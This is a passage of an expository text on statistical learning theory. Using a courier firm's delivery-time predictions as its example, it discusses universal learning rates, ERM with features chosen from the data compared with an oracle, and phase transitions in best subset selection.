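A class of infinite VC dimension can therefore still be easy to learn. Suppose that the firm records distance and weight in whole units, and that the class contains every rule meeting one requirement: if the rule predicts "late" for a parcel, it also predicts "late" for every parcel that is at least as heavy and goes at least as far. Take any number of parcels, each of which goes farther than the previous one but weighs less. The requirement never links two of them, so the class can label them in all possible ways, and its VC dimension is infinite. Now suppose that an opponent keeps asking about parcels whose labels are still open, and the answer is always "late". The first answer settles every parcel that is at least as heavy and goes at least as far, which leaves open parcels in only finitely many rows and columns of the grid of distances and weights. Each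 later answer either cuts an open row or column down to finitely many parcels or removes at least one open parcel. The questions must therefore end, so the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Bousquet and colleagues gave this example for any number of features.

The table compares ERM with the best learner. The non-decreasing rules are those on distance and weight.

| Class | ERM, no noise | ERM, noisy labels | Best learner, noisy labels |
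|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three members | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | $1/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ |
| Singletons on whole numbers | $(\log n)/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ |
| Thresholds on the real line | $1/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Half-planes | $(\log n)/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Non-decreasing rules | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | $e^{-o(n)}$ |

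Hanneke and Moran's learner trains two predictors and chooses between them on held-out data. The first comes from a method whose risk approaches the lowest possible risk on every distribution. If the class does not come close to the Bayes classifier, this predictor eventually has lower risk than every member of the class, and its excess risk becomes negative. The second predictor handles the remaining case. For the classes with the rate $e^{-o(n)}$, it uses a winning strategy for the question game. This strategy makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of answers consistent with the class.

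Even under Massart noise, no learner can be exponentially fast on an infinite class. Suppose $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is an eluder sequence in which $x_i$ has probability $2^{-i}$ and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. In an alternative distribution, the labels from $x_{10}$ onwards instead match, without noise, the member of the class that first errs at $x_{10}$. A sample of 10,000 records contains about 20 from $x_{10}$ onwards. With probability at least $10^{-20}$, noise makes all 20 agree with the alternative, and a learner that would do well under the alternative must then be wrong at $x_{10}$. At 10 million records, the same argument at $x_{20}$ also involves about 20 records and gives the same bound, provided the learner has learned the corresponding alternative by then. An exponential rate would have fallen much further between these two sample sizes. The loss is tiny compared with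 the difference between the last two columns of the table.

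## Regression with features chosen from the data

With squared error, a convex class satisfies the variance condition whatever the distribution of the labels. The courier firm benefited from this because it had fixed its ten features in advance. If the firm lets the data decide which features to use, the class is no longer convex, and two quite different sets of features can predict almost equally well. El Hanchi and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 paper by comparing ERM with an *oracle*, an imaginary procedure that is given the best features in advance and only has to fit the weights.

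### A union of linear classes

A *feature map* turns the raw record of a parcel (addresses, weight, time of dispatch, weather) into $d$ numbers. The firm has a collection of maps $\phi_t$, for $t$ in a set $T$, and predicts the delivery time as $\langle w, \phi_t(X)\rangle$. ERM fits least squares with every map and keeps the $t$ and $w$ with the lowest empirical risk. The loss is half the squared error, as before.

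Each map gives a linear class, and the hypothesis class is the union of these classes. Suppose $d = 1$, one map returns the distance and another returns the weight. The average of a prediction based on distance and one based on weight uses both features, so it belongs to neither linear class, and the convexity argument fails.

Let $w^*(t)$ be the best weights for map $t$, and let $\varepsilon(t)$ be the excess risk that remains with those weights. The best map $t^*$ has $\varepsilon(t^*) = 0$. If ERM returns $\hat t$ and $\hat w$, its excess risk is

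$$\varepsilon(\hat t) + \big[R(\hat t,\hat w) - R(\hat t, w^*(\hat t))\big],$$

the cost of a poor map plus the cost of estimating its weights.

For a map fixed before the firm sees the data, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the sum exactly, assuming Gaussian features and noise. With half the squared error and $n > d+1$, the expected excess risk is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{d\,(\sigma^2+2\varepsilon)}{2(n-d-1)}.$$

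The signal that a poor map misses acts as extra noise of variance $2\varepsilon$. With ten features, unit noise and 1,000 records, the excess risk is 0.0051 for both the oracle and the best map, 0.015 for a map with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.11 for one with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

With few records, the oracle's map may not have the lowest expected risk. The same paper's formula implies that with 100 records, a three-feature map with $\varepsilon$ below 0.039 has lower expected risk than a ten-feature map with $\varepsilon = 0$. El Hanchi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every map the same number of features.

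### Matching the oracle

Fitting the weights to the sample lowers the empirical risk of every map, good or bad. For map $t$, the lowest empirical risk is approximately

$$R_n(t,w^*(t)) - \frac{G_n^2(t)}{2n}, \qquad G_n^2(t) = n\,\big\|\Sigma(t)^{-1/2}\,\nabla R_n(t,w^*(t))\big\|^2,$$

where $\Sigma(t)$ is the covariance matrix of the map's features. The quantity $G_n^2(t)$ has mean $\sigma^2 d$ if the noise is constant. By the exact formula for least squares, $G_n^2(t)/(2n)$ is also approximately the excess risk due to the fitted weights. The more a map gains from overfitting on the sample, the more it loses on new parcels.

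ERM's map has an empirical risk no higher than that of $t^*$ with weights $w^*(t^*)$. Suppose that, before any fitting, the empirical difference in risk between each map and $t^*$ is close to its true value $\varepsilon(t)$. ERM can then choose a map only if its gain from overfitting covers that difference, so

$$\varepsilon(\hat t) \lesssim \frac{G_n^2(\hat t)}{2n}.$$

Fitting the weights adds another $G_n^2(\hat t)/(2n)$ to the excess risk, so the total is at most about $G_n^2(\hat t)/n$. The oracle's excess risk is about $G_n^2(t^*)/(2n)$.

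Theorem 3 makes this comparison precise in the limit of large samples. If $T$ is not too large and the best map is unique, then $\varepsilon(\hat t)$ tends to zero in probability. Let $Q(1-\delta)$ be the value that $\|Z\|^2$ exceeds with probability $\delta$, where $Z$ is the Gaussian vector in the limit law for least squares with map $t^*$. If $q_n(1-\delta)$ is the corresponding value for ERM's excess risk, then

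$$\tfrac12\,Q(1-\delta) \;\le\; \liminf_n\, n\,q_n(1-\delta) \;\le\; \limsup_n\, n\,q_n(1-\delta) \;\le\; Q(1-\delta).$$

The left-hand side is the oracle's limit, so ERM is at most a factor of two worse. For ten features and unit noise, the oracle's excess risk stays below $9.2/n$ in 95% of large samples, as for any single linear class of that size. ERM's limit is at most $18.3/n$, a bound that does not depend on the number of maps.

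The factor of two disappears when the collection is finite. The smallest positive $\varepsilon(t)$ is then a fixed gap, and $\varepsilon(\hat t)$ tends to zero, so ERM chooses $t^*$ with probability tending to one and its excess risk has the same limit law as the oracle's. The same argument covers any infinite collection that meets the theorem's conditions and has a gap between the best map and the rest.

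Like the universal rates in classification, these guarantees hold for a fixed distribution and a fixed collection, and they do not bound how long the firm must wait.

ERM may need many records before wrong choices of feature stop dominating its excess risk. Suppose that the delivery time is $X_1 + 0.99X_2$ plus noise, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise are independent standard Gaussians, and that the firm may use only one of the two features. The first has the lower risk, by about 0.01. At 10,000 records ERM picks the wrong feature about 28% of the time, which adds 0.0028 to its expected excess risk, while the oracle's excess risk is 0.0001. The excess risk from wrong choices falls to the level of the oracle's excess risk only at about 350,000 records. If the gap between the features shrank like $1/\sqrt n$, ERM would have the slow rate, as it does with the two constant predictions for the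 coin.

In this example, both features leave part of the signal unexplained, which makes choosing between them much harder. Their risks nearly agree, but the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If instead the best map captures everything predictable and leaves only noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predictions of a map with excess risk $\varepsilon$ differ from the best map's by only $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in root mean square. The variance of the loss difference is then about $2\sigma^2\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, and telling the two maps apart takes of the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ records instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

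### What "not too large" means

Theorem 3 places two kinds of condition on $T$. A family of averages is *Glivenko–Cantelli* if the law of large numbers holds uniformly over the family, so that the largest error in the family tends to zero. It is *Donsker* if the central limit theorem holds uniformly, so that the errors, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converge jointly to a Gaussian process. Both conditions limit the size of the collection under the actual distribution.

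The theorem requires the Glivenko–Cantelli property for three families, each indexed by the maps:

- the sample covariance matrices of the features, rescaled so that each has the identity matrix as its mean;
- the gradients of the empirical risk at $w^*(t)$, also rescaled;
- the ratios of the empirical difference in risk to the true one,
$$\frac{R_n(t,w^*(t))-R_n(t^*,w^*(t^*))}{\varepsilon(t)}, \quad\text{which have mean 1}.$$

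The gradients must also be Donsker. A finite collection satisfies all of these conditions if the features and the target have finite variances and the gradients have finite second moments.

An infinite collection can violate the covariance condition even when each map has a single feature. Suppose the firm considers every feature of the form "the distance lies between $a$ and $b$". However many records it has, some narrow band contains none of them. The feature for that band is zero for every record, so its rescaled sample covariance is 0 instead of 1. Considering only bands that contain at least 1% of all parcels restores the condition.

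The condition on ratios is harder to satisfy. Suppose the firm's features are a constant, the distance, and the number of kilometres beyond a bend at $t$. The predicted delivery time is then a broken line, and ERM can place the bend at any distance. Moving the bend a small distance $\tau$ from its best position changes the predictions by an amount proportional to $\tau$. If the true relationship is a broken line, the risk rises in proportion to $\tau^2$. With noisy data, the empirical difference in risk has an error proportional to $\tau/\sqrt n$, so the error in the ratio is proportional to $1/(\tau\sqrt n)$. At every sample size, this error grows without limit as $\tau$ shrinks, so Theorem 3 does not apply.

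When ERM also chooses the features, its excess risk can be far more than twice the oracle's. Under the usual regularity conditions, nonlinear least squares has an excess risk of about $\sigma^2/(2n)$ for each free parameter. The position of the bend counts as one more parameter, so ERM's excess risk is $4\sigma^2/(2n)$, still within a factor of two of the $3\sigma^2/(2n)$ for an oracle that knows the bend. Now let each of ten features be the positive part of a weighted sum of 20 measurements, with ERM also choosing the 20 weights inside each feature. Scaling a feature's inner weights up and its outer weight down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the class has about 200 free parameters. The oracle knows the inner weights and fits only ten parameters, so ERM's excess risk is about 20 times the oracle's in the limit.

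When the best map leaves only Gaussian noise, the condition on ratios requires a gap between zero and the positive values of $\varepsilon(t)$. For a map with $\varepsilon(t)$ below about $2\sigma^2/n$, the sampling error in the difference exceeds the difference. If some maps have arbitrarily small positive $\varepsilon(t)$, this happens at every sample size. In this setting, Theorem 3 therefore covers only collections with a gap, for which ERM matches the oracle exactly.

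In 2006, Koltchinskii studied ratios of this kind for general classes, but only over members whose excess risk is at least some level $\delta$. This cut-off avoids division by tiny numbers, but the complexity of the members below it still enters the bound. For a smooth family of maps, the extra parameters come from these nearby members. In the slides for a talk on their paper, El Hanchi and colleagues list as future work checking whether their assumptions hold for model classes and distributions of practical interest.

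### Several equally good maps

If several maps tie for best, let $T^*$ be the set of tied maps and $Z(s)$ the Gaussian vector for map $s$. The lower limit in Theorem 3 then uses the smallest $\|Z(s)\|^2$ over $T^*$, and the upper limit uses the largest. For finite $T$, $n$ times the excess risk lies in the limit between half the smallest value and half the largest. Ties therefore preserve the $1/n$ rate for a fixed distribution. Koltchinskii's basic bound does not give this rate when the tied predictors differ, because its near-best sets never shrink to a point.

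Where the excess risk of ERM falls between these limits depends on whether the tied maps make the same predictions. Suppose that nine features appear in every map and carry all of the signal, while the tenth differs from map to map and is useless. All the maps then contain the same best predictor, so they are equally good. ERM chooses the map whose useless feature best fits the noise, which gives the upper limit. With unit noise, independent features and 1,000 maps, the mean excess risk is about $10.4/n$, compared with $5/n$ for an oracle told to use any one of the maps. With a million maps it is about $17/n$. This part of the effect of class size remains however large $n$ is, because more data cannot separate equally good maps.

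For finitely many ties, the paper bounds the mean of the largest $\|Z(s)\|^2$ by

$$80\,(1+\log|T^*|)\,\max_{s\in T^*}\mathbb{E}\|Z(s)\|^2.$$

In the example with 1,000 maps, the bound is about $3{,}200/n$, some 300 times the actual excess risk. The logarithm is correct for maps that differ only in a useless feature, but the constant is much too large. The bound also multiplies all $d$ features by the logarithm, whereas the search here inflates the contribution of only one.

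Two tied maps that predict differently behave better. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the earlier example had equal coefficients, the empirical risks of the two choices would differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, much larger than the order $1/n$ gains from overfitting, and ERM would pick each feature half of the time. The difference in empirical risk and the gradient of either map are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with mean zero, so reversing all their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. The reversal switches which map ERM chooses but keeps the size of each gradient the same. The size of a map's gradient is therefore independent of whether ERM chooses that map, and ERM's excess risk has the same limit law as that of an oracle that picks between the two maps by tossing a coin. This symmetry argument fails with three or more tied maps, but the limits above still hold.

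### Shrinking sets of maps

For finite samples, Theorem 4 bounds the excess risk by the complexity of only those maps that ERM might still choose after $n$ records.

Suppose the sample is good enough for two things to hold for every map. The sample covariance is at least half the true one in every direction, and the empirical difference in risk from $t^*$ is at least half the true one. Replacing the approximations in the earlier argument by these factors of two gives

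$$\varepsilon(\hat t) \le \frac{2\,G_n^2(\hat t)}{n}, \qquad \text{excess risk of ERM} \le \frac{4\,G_n^2(\hat t)}{n}.$$

At the start, all we know about $\hat t$ is that it belongs to $T$, so we have to bound $G_n^2(\hat t)$ by its largest value over $T$. By Markov's inequality that largest value is at most $1/\delta$ times its mean, except with probability $\delta$. So $\hat t$ must belong to the smaller set

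$$F(S) = \Big\{t\in T:\ \varepsilon(t) \le \frac{2}{n\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{s\in S}G_n^2(s)\Big\}$$

with $S = T$. We then repeat the argument with $F(T)$ in place of $T$. The largest value over a smaller set has a smaller mean, so the threshold on $\varepsilon(t)$ can only fall. Hence $F(F(T))$ lies inside $F(T)$, and so on. This is Koltchinskii's iteration, applied to the maps instead of the individual predictors.

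After $k$ passes, with total failure probability $\delta$, the theorem bounds the excess risk by $24/(n\delta)$ times the mean of the largest $G_n^2(s)$ over the remaining set. If this mean stays bounded over all of $T$ as $n$ grows, the bound falls like $1/n$. Every map with positive $\varepsilon(t)$ then eventually drops out, leaving only the best maps.

For finite $T$, El Hanchi and colleagues bound the mean of the largest $G_n^2(s)$ over a set $S$ by $1+\log|S|$ times the largest single mean, up to constants and lower-order terms. With constant noise, the largest single mean is $\sigma^2d$. Suppose there are 1,000 maps with ten features each, unit noise and $\delta = 0.1$. Besides the best map, nine have an excess risk of 0.01, 90 have 0.1 and 900 have 0.5. The threshold is $200\,(1+\log|S|)/n$ if we leave out the constants in the complexity bound, treat the noise as equal for all maps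 and ignore the division of $\delta$ among the passes.

| Records | First threshold | Maps left | Second threshold | Maps left | $1+\log|S|$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 100 | 0.112 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0158 | 10 | 0.0066 | 1 | 1 |

With 1,000 records, the bound includes the complexity of the whole collection of feature maps. With 10,000, it no longer includes the 900 worst maps, and with 100,000 it is the same as for a single linear class. The set of remaining maps shrinks at about 3,200, 11,200 and 66,000 records. With only one pass, it would not shrink to the best map until about 158,000 records.

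Dividing the failure probability among the passes removes most of this advantage. Theorem 4 assigns $\delta/(2k)$ to each of its $k$ passes, so every extra pass raises all the thresholds. In the example, eliminating every map but the best takes about 316,000 records with one pass, 264,000 with two and 396,000 with three.

The logarithm can also overstate the complexity. If the 1,000 maps have unrelated features and the same noise level, the largest $G_n^2$ among them has a mean of about 31, not 79. For 100 maps the mean is 25, not 56, because searching over many maps adds to the mean of 10 for a single map instead of multiplying it. Maps with nearly the same features would raise the mean even less.

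ERM finds the best map with far fewer records than these thresholds suggest. If the best map leaves only noise and the features are Gaussian, the difference in empirical risk between it and any one of its nine close competitors has a variance of about $0.02/n$. A normal approximation that also accounts for the different gains from overfitting puts the probability of a wrong choice below 10% at 1,500 records and below 1% at 2,500. Markov's inequality accounts for much of the discrepancy, since it introduces a factor of ten at 90% confidence, where a Gaussian tail would introduce a much smaller one.

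### The whole collection in the burn-in

The iteration only starts once the covariances and the differences in risk are within a factor of two for every map, including the bad ones, so this condition still depends on the global size of $T$.

For the covariances, the finite version of the theorem requires $n$ to be at least

$$(512\,\lambda+6)\,\log(e\,d\,|T|)$$

plus a term for the confidence level. Here $\lambda$ measures how variable the features are, and it equals $d+1$ for Gaussian features. For ten features the expression is about 18,600 records for one map, 57,600 for a thousand and 96,500 for a million. Going from one map to a million thus multiplies this part of the burn-in by about five, but has no lasting effect on the rate.

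The differences in risk can require far more records. Let

$$\Delta_n(t) = \sqrt n\,\Big(1-\frac{R_n(t,w^*(t))-R_n(t^*,w^*(t^*))}{\varepsilon(t)}\Big)$$

be the relative amount by which the sample understates the difference between $t$ and $t^*$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$. For finite $T$, the proof works once $n$ is at least $24/\delta$ times the mean square of the largest $\Delta_n(t)$. The variance of $\Delta_n(t)$ is the variance of the loss difference divided by $\varepsilon(t)^2$, which makes close competitors the main obstacle. In the illustration, again with a best map that leaves only noise, it is about 202 for a map at 0.01, 22 for one at 0.1 and 6 for one at 0.5. The nine close maps alone bring the mean square of the largest to about 520, and at $\delta = 0.1$ the condition asks for about 125,000 records. El Hanchi and colleagues' general bound for finite collections multiplies the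 largest variance by $25\,(1+\log|T|)$, which would push the requirement to nearly ten million.

So the table shows how the sets shrink, not how large $n$ must be for the theorem to hold with its constants. The printed condition on $n$ in Theorem 4 also has the means of the largest covariance error and the largest $\Delta_n(t)$ to the first power, but the proof needs their squares. Correcting this changes the size of the burn-in but not the argument.

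The burn-in grows as the gap between two maps' risks shrinks. For the firm choosing between $X_1$ and $0.99X_2$, the variance of $\Delta_n$ is about 30,000, compared with 202 for a competitor at the same distance when the best map leaves only noise. The theorem then applies only after ERM has in effect learned which feature is better. Its intermediate stage, in which several maps remain and the rate is already $1/n$, is most useful when $d$ is large, because the error from estimating many weights can then exceed differences in risk that are already detectable from the sample.

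### Limits and related results

El Hanchi and colleagues give no explicit bounds for any infinite collection. For finite $T$ they bound the largest of the three errors by a worst-case argument, but for infinite $T$ the worst case can be infinite. A useful bound would need a separate analysis of each family of maps.

The theorems apply to the exact minimiser of the empirical risk but do not give a way to compute it. With a thousand feature maps, computing it takes a thousand least-squares fits, but a larger collection may permit only an approximate search, and the theorems do not cover the predictor that such a search returns. The bound in Theorem 4 also has the same factor $1/\delta$ as the bound for a single linear class.

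The results cover only squared error. The proofs use only one property of that loss, its exact second-order Taylor expansion, so the argument should extend to losses whose expansion error can be bounded. The paper mentions logistic regression as the main example.

The paper also leaves open whether ERM is the best method for these classes in the worst case. The earlier results on averaging suggest that it is not if the learner may combine maps. In the example with two nearly equal features, the average of the two best one-feature predictors has a risk of about 0.75, while each alone has a risk of about 1. But the average uses both features, so a firm that can afford only one measurement per parcel has to choose one predictor.

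No direct extension or experimental test of Theorems 3 and 4 seems to have appeared, but several results compare a learner with an oracle in related problems. In van der Laan's guide to ERM, the loss depends on an auxiliary function that the learner must also estimate from data. If that function is easy enough to estimate, ERM has the same rate as an oracle that knows it, even when the learner uses the same records to estimate the function and to run ERM. This holds only up to constants, whereas Theorem 3 limits the factor to two.

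*Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) learns linear feature maps from one sample and fits the predictor on an independent one. Its error bound is the sum of the oracle's rate and the error from learning the maps, which grows when some kinds of data are much scarcer than others. Once the error from learning the maps is the smaller term, the learned maps give the same leading rate as the true ones. The labelled records play no part in choosing the maps, so a map cannot be chosen because it fits their noise. This can happen in El Hanchi and colleagues' ERM. They apply their theorems to selecting a few variables from many, where the number of candidate maps grows so quickly that the burn-in becomes the main difficulty.

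## Selecting a subset of variables with too few samples

Suppose the courier firm records 1,000 variables for each parcel but wants to predict the delivery time from only ten of them. *Best subset selection* fits a least-squares predictor on every set of ten variables and keeps the one with the lowest empirical risk. It is ERM over all linear predictors that use at most $s$ of $d$ variables, and each subset acts as one feature map. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $s = 10$ there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ subsets.

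### With enough records

An oracle that knows the right variables has an excess risk of order $\sigma^2s/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Garvesh Raskutti, Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu showed that, for fixed inputs, the best possible worst-case excess risk is of order $\sigma^2s\log(d/s)/n$, where the extra factor $\log(d/s)$ is 4.6 here.

The logarithm is easiest to see when no variable has an effect. If the variables are independent and $n$ is large, each one lowers the empirical risk by an amount proportional to the square of a standard Gaussian. For ten variables fixed in advance, these squares add up to ten on average. ERM selects the ten variables with the largest squares out of 1,000, and these add up to about 84, so its excess risk is more than eight times that of the fixed choice.

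On a fixed distribution, the logarithmic factor can disappear as $n$ grows. When the best predictor is unique and uses exactly $s$ variables, El Hanchi and colleagues bound the excess risk by $(\sigma^2s/n)\,a_n$, ignoring constants and the confidence level, where $a_n$ falls to one as $n$ grows. Roughly, $a_n$ is one plus the logarithm of the number of subsets that their iteration has not excluded. It starts at about 55, so the bound improves on the worst-case rate only when fewer than about 40 subsets remain.

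It matters that exactly $s$ variables have an effect. If only nine do and the firm still selects ten, 991 subsets tie for best. ERM's excess risk then stays at about twice the oracle's, as it did for the feature maps that differed only in a useless feature.

The bound also has a burn-in of order $s^2\log(d/s)$ for Gaussian variables, which is 460 records without the constants and about 323,000 with them. El Hanchi and colleagues strongly suspect that this burn-in is larger than necessary. Their proof uses a general inequality for random matrices. The logarithm in that inequality is accurate only when the matrices are nearly independent, and the covariance matrices of overlapping subsets are not.

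For Gaussian variables, a direct argument does better. The proof requires every subset's sample covariance to be at least half its true covariance in every direction. A standard bound on the smallest singular value of a Gaussian matrix shows that the probability of failure for one subset is exponentially small in $n$. Summing over all subsets gives a burn-in of order $s\log(d/s)$. With constants included, about 2,200 records are enough for the covariance condition to hold with 95% confidence, but ERM also has to distinguish the right subset from the others.

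### The evidence in each record

*The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression* (Reeves, Xu and Zadik, 2019) studies a simplified problem. The variables are independent standard Gaussians, $s$ of them have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, and every subset of size $s$ is equally likely to be the true one. The outcome includes Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The nonzero weights are known to be 1, so ERM only has to choose a subset.

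The outcome has variance $s+\sigma^2$, and the true subset explains all of it except $\sigma^2$. A subset that contains none of the true variables can fit equally well only by luck. In a typical sample the probability of this is about $(1+s/\sigma^2)^{-n/2}$. With $s = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, each record therefore cuts the number of lucky subsets by a factor of about 3.3, and 45 records are needed to bring $2.6\times10^{23}$ down to one. In general, the critical sample size is the logarithm of the number of subsets divided by the evidence per record:

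$$n^* = \frac{\log\binom ds}{\frac12\log(1+s/\sigma^2)} \approx \frac{2s\log(d/s)}{\log(1+s/\sigma^2)}.$$

Reeves and colleagues use the expression on the right, which gives 38 records in the example. The two agree when $d/s$ is very large.

Other wrong subsets contain some of the true variables. If such a subset misses $\ell$ of them, the probability that it fits at least as well as the true subset is at most $(1+\ell/(2\sigma^2))^{-n/2}$. This bound averages over all samples, including unusually noisy ones, so it is more conservative than the estimate above.

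| True variables missed | Number of subsets | Records at which the bound on the expected number of better-fitting subsets reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 45 |
| 2 | $2.2\times10^7$ | 49 |
| 5 | $2.0\times10^{15}$ | 56 |
| 9 | $2.4\times10^{22}$ | 60 |
| 10 | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | 60 |

The subsets that miss nearly all the relevant variables take longest to rule out, because there are so many of them, whereas among the forecasting programs the near-best ones took longest. The total over all rows, including those left out of the table, is about 4.7 at 60 records, 0.1 at 65 and below 0.01 at 70.

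Real weights differ in size and real variables are correlated. Gao and Aragam (2025), in *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence*, find the sample size that the best method needs for Gaussian variables with any covariance. Up to constants and a factor of $\log s$, it is the larger of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log d}{\omega\,\beta_{\min}^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\binom{d-s}{s},$$

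and best subset selection attains it. Here $\beta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero weight, and $\omega$ measures how much of the variables in one subset those in another leave unexplained. Missing more variables makes a subset easier to detect but also makes such subsets more numerous. The two effects cancel, which is why the first term involves only $\log d$.

If one variable has weight 0.1 and the noise variance is 1, the first term is already about 690 for independent variables. If two variables have a correlation of 0.99, $\omega$ is at most 0.02 and the term grows at least fiftyfold. Such a correlation is only a mild problem for prediction. Under half the squared error, replacing a variable of weight 1 with another whose correlation with it is 0.99 gives an excess risk of about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for leaving the variable out.

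### All or nothing

What does ERM return when the sample is too small? Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition*, answer this for the same model by estimating how well the luckiest wrong subset fits. Among subsets that miss a fraction $\zeta$ of the true variables, the smallest root-mean-square residual is, up to a constant factor, at least

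$$\Gamma(\zeta) = \sqrt{2\zeta s+\sigma^2}\;\exp\Big(-\frac{\zeta s\log d}{n}\Big).$$

The square root is the typical residual of a single subset of this kind, and the exponential is the gain from taking the best of about $d^{\zeta s}$ of them. In their example a billion variables are available, ten matter and the noise variance is 1. The function then takes these values:

| Records | No true variable missed | Half missed | All missed |
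|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 137 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.70 | 3.03 |

With 100 records, some entirely wrong subset fits better than the true one, which leaves only the noise as its residual. The logarithm of $\Gamma$ is concave in $\zeta$, so the smallest value is always at one end of the range, where the subset is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The best fit switches from an entirely wrong subset to the true one at $2s\log d/\log(1+2s/\sigma^2)$ records, which is 137 here. This formula has the same limiting behaviour as $n^*$ in the cases that Gamarnik and Zadik consider, where $s$ is much smaller than $d$ and the noise is weak compared with the signal.

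They prove that ERM behaves this way. As the problem grows, the fraction of true variables that ERM misses tends to zero if the sample exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, and to one if the sample falls short by any fixed percentage but is still at least of order $s\log s$. An entirely wrong subset has twice the excess risk of always predicting zero, since it omits $s$ variables that matter and adds $s$ that do not.

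Gamarnik and Zadik left open whether a different method could find part of the subset below the threshold. Reeves and colleagues proved that none can if the signal is strong enough and $s$ is well below $\sqrt d$. Every method then has an expected squared error in the weights of at least $s(1+o(1))$, the error of the best guess without data. Above the threshold, ERM's error is a vanishing fraction of $s$.

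Their explanation uses information theory. In the example with 1,000 variables, identifying the subset takes $\log\binom{1000}{10} = 53.9$ units of information. One record supplies at most $\frac12\log 11 = 1.2$ units, and only if the learner still knows nothing about the subset, because partial knowledge makes the next outcome more predictable. If 45 records are just enough, each must have supplied the maximum, so the learner knew nothing about the subset until the end.

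The theorems describe a limit that no real dataset comes near. The lower bound's conditions require $s/\sigma^2$ of about nine million and $d/s$ of about $10^{165}$ for it to cover even samples of half the critical size. The upper bound is weak at moderate sizes too. With 1,000 variables, ten true ones and unit noise, it applies only from 124 records, where it allows a probability of up to 55% that ERM misses three or more true variables. The sum over subsets above gives a failure probability below 1% at 70 records.

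The transition is also less extreme when $s$ is a fixed fraction of $d$. With a strong signal, the smallest achievable error still drops suddenly at a critical sample size, which is somewhat larger than $n^*$. But partial recovery is already possible just below that size, and recovery is nearly complete just above it. As the fraction shrinks, the drop approaches the all-or-nothing step.

Finding the best subset can be difficult even when there are enough records to identify it. In the row for 200 records, the true subset fits best, but a search that starts from an entirely wrong subset must pass through half-right subsets that fit worse. At 500 records, each correction improves the fit. This change happens at $(2s+\sigma^2)\log d$, about 435 records, which is also where the *lasso* begins to recover the subset exactly. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute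 values, and computers can solve it quickly.

*Price of Quality* (2026), which studies samples of mixed quality, still distinguishes the sample size that makes recovery possible from the larger one that known fast algorithms need. *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) proves a weaker version of the transition for measurements in which most entries are zero, and finds that such measurements require more records. Gao and Aragam show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there is a gap between the best method and every fast one for some correlated variables.

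### Simulations with weak signals

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported in 2016 that best subset selection predicted better than the faster methods they compared it with in simulations. The signals in these simulations were strong, with a *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) that ranged from about 2 to 10. The SNR is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the noise variance.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the comparison at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. *Forward stepwise selection* adds one variable at a time, always the one that most improves the fit. The variables were Gaussian, with correlations that decayed with the distance between their positions in the list. For each method, they chose the number of variables or the amount of shrinkage using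 a separate validation set as large as the training set, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

The table shows the SNR at which best subset selection overtakes the lasso when neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.35 and the first $s$ weights are 1. For comparison, the last column gives the SNR at which $n^*$, computed from the exact number of subsets, equals the sample size.

| Records | Variables | True variables | Best subset overtakes the lasso | Sample size equals $n^*$ |
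|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | no clear point up to 6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | no clear point up to 6 | 1.9 |

In the last two settings, most of the SNR values tested lie below the threshold, where the data contain too little evidence for even an exhaustive search to identify the subset. In the first two, the threshold is far below the crossing point. The difficulty there comes from noise in the fitted weights and from weak individual variables, which ERM can easily swap for useless ones, rather than from the number of unrelated subsets.

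An SNR of 2 means that a perfect predictor would explain two thirds of the variance in the outcome. Hastie and colleagues consider even half rare for noisy observational data, and 20% more typical. At 20%, the SNR is 0.25 and the formula gives about 480 records for ten variables out of 1,000. They also say that explaining 2% of the variance of financial returns would be considered huge, and at that level the formula gives about 5,300 records.

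The solver's limit of three minutes per subset size may have hurt best subset selection at high SNR. In the two settings with 1,000 variables, the solver proved its answer optimal for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average. A full run for the last setting took about 144 minutes, compared with 0.019 seconds for the lasso. Forward stepwise selection predicted about as well as best subset selection in every setting and took well under a second.

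The *relaxed lasso* did best overall. It averages the lasso's weights with a plain least-squares fit on the variables the lasso selects, and the validation data determine how much of the lasso's shrinkage to keep. The journal version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2020), concludes that the relaxed lasso does about as well as the lasso at low SNR and nearly as well as best subset selection at high SNR.

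### Searching without shrinking

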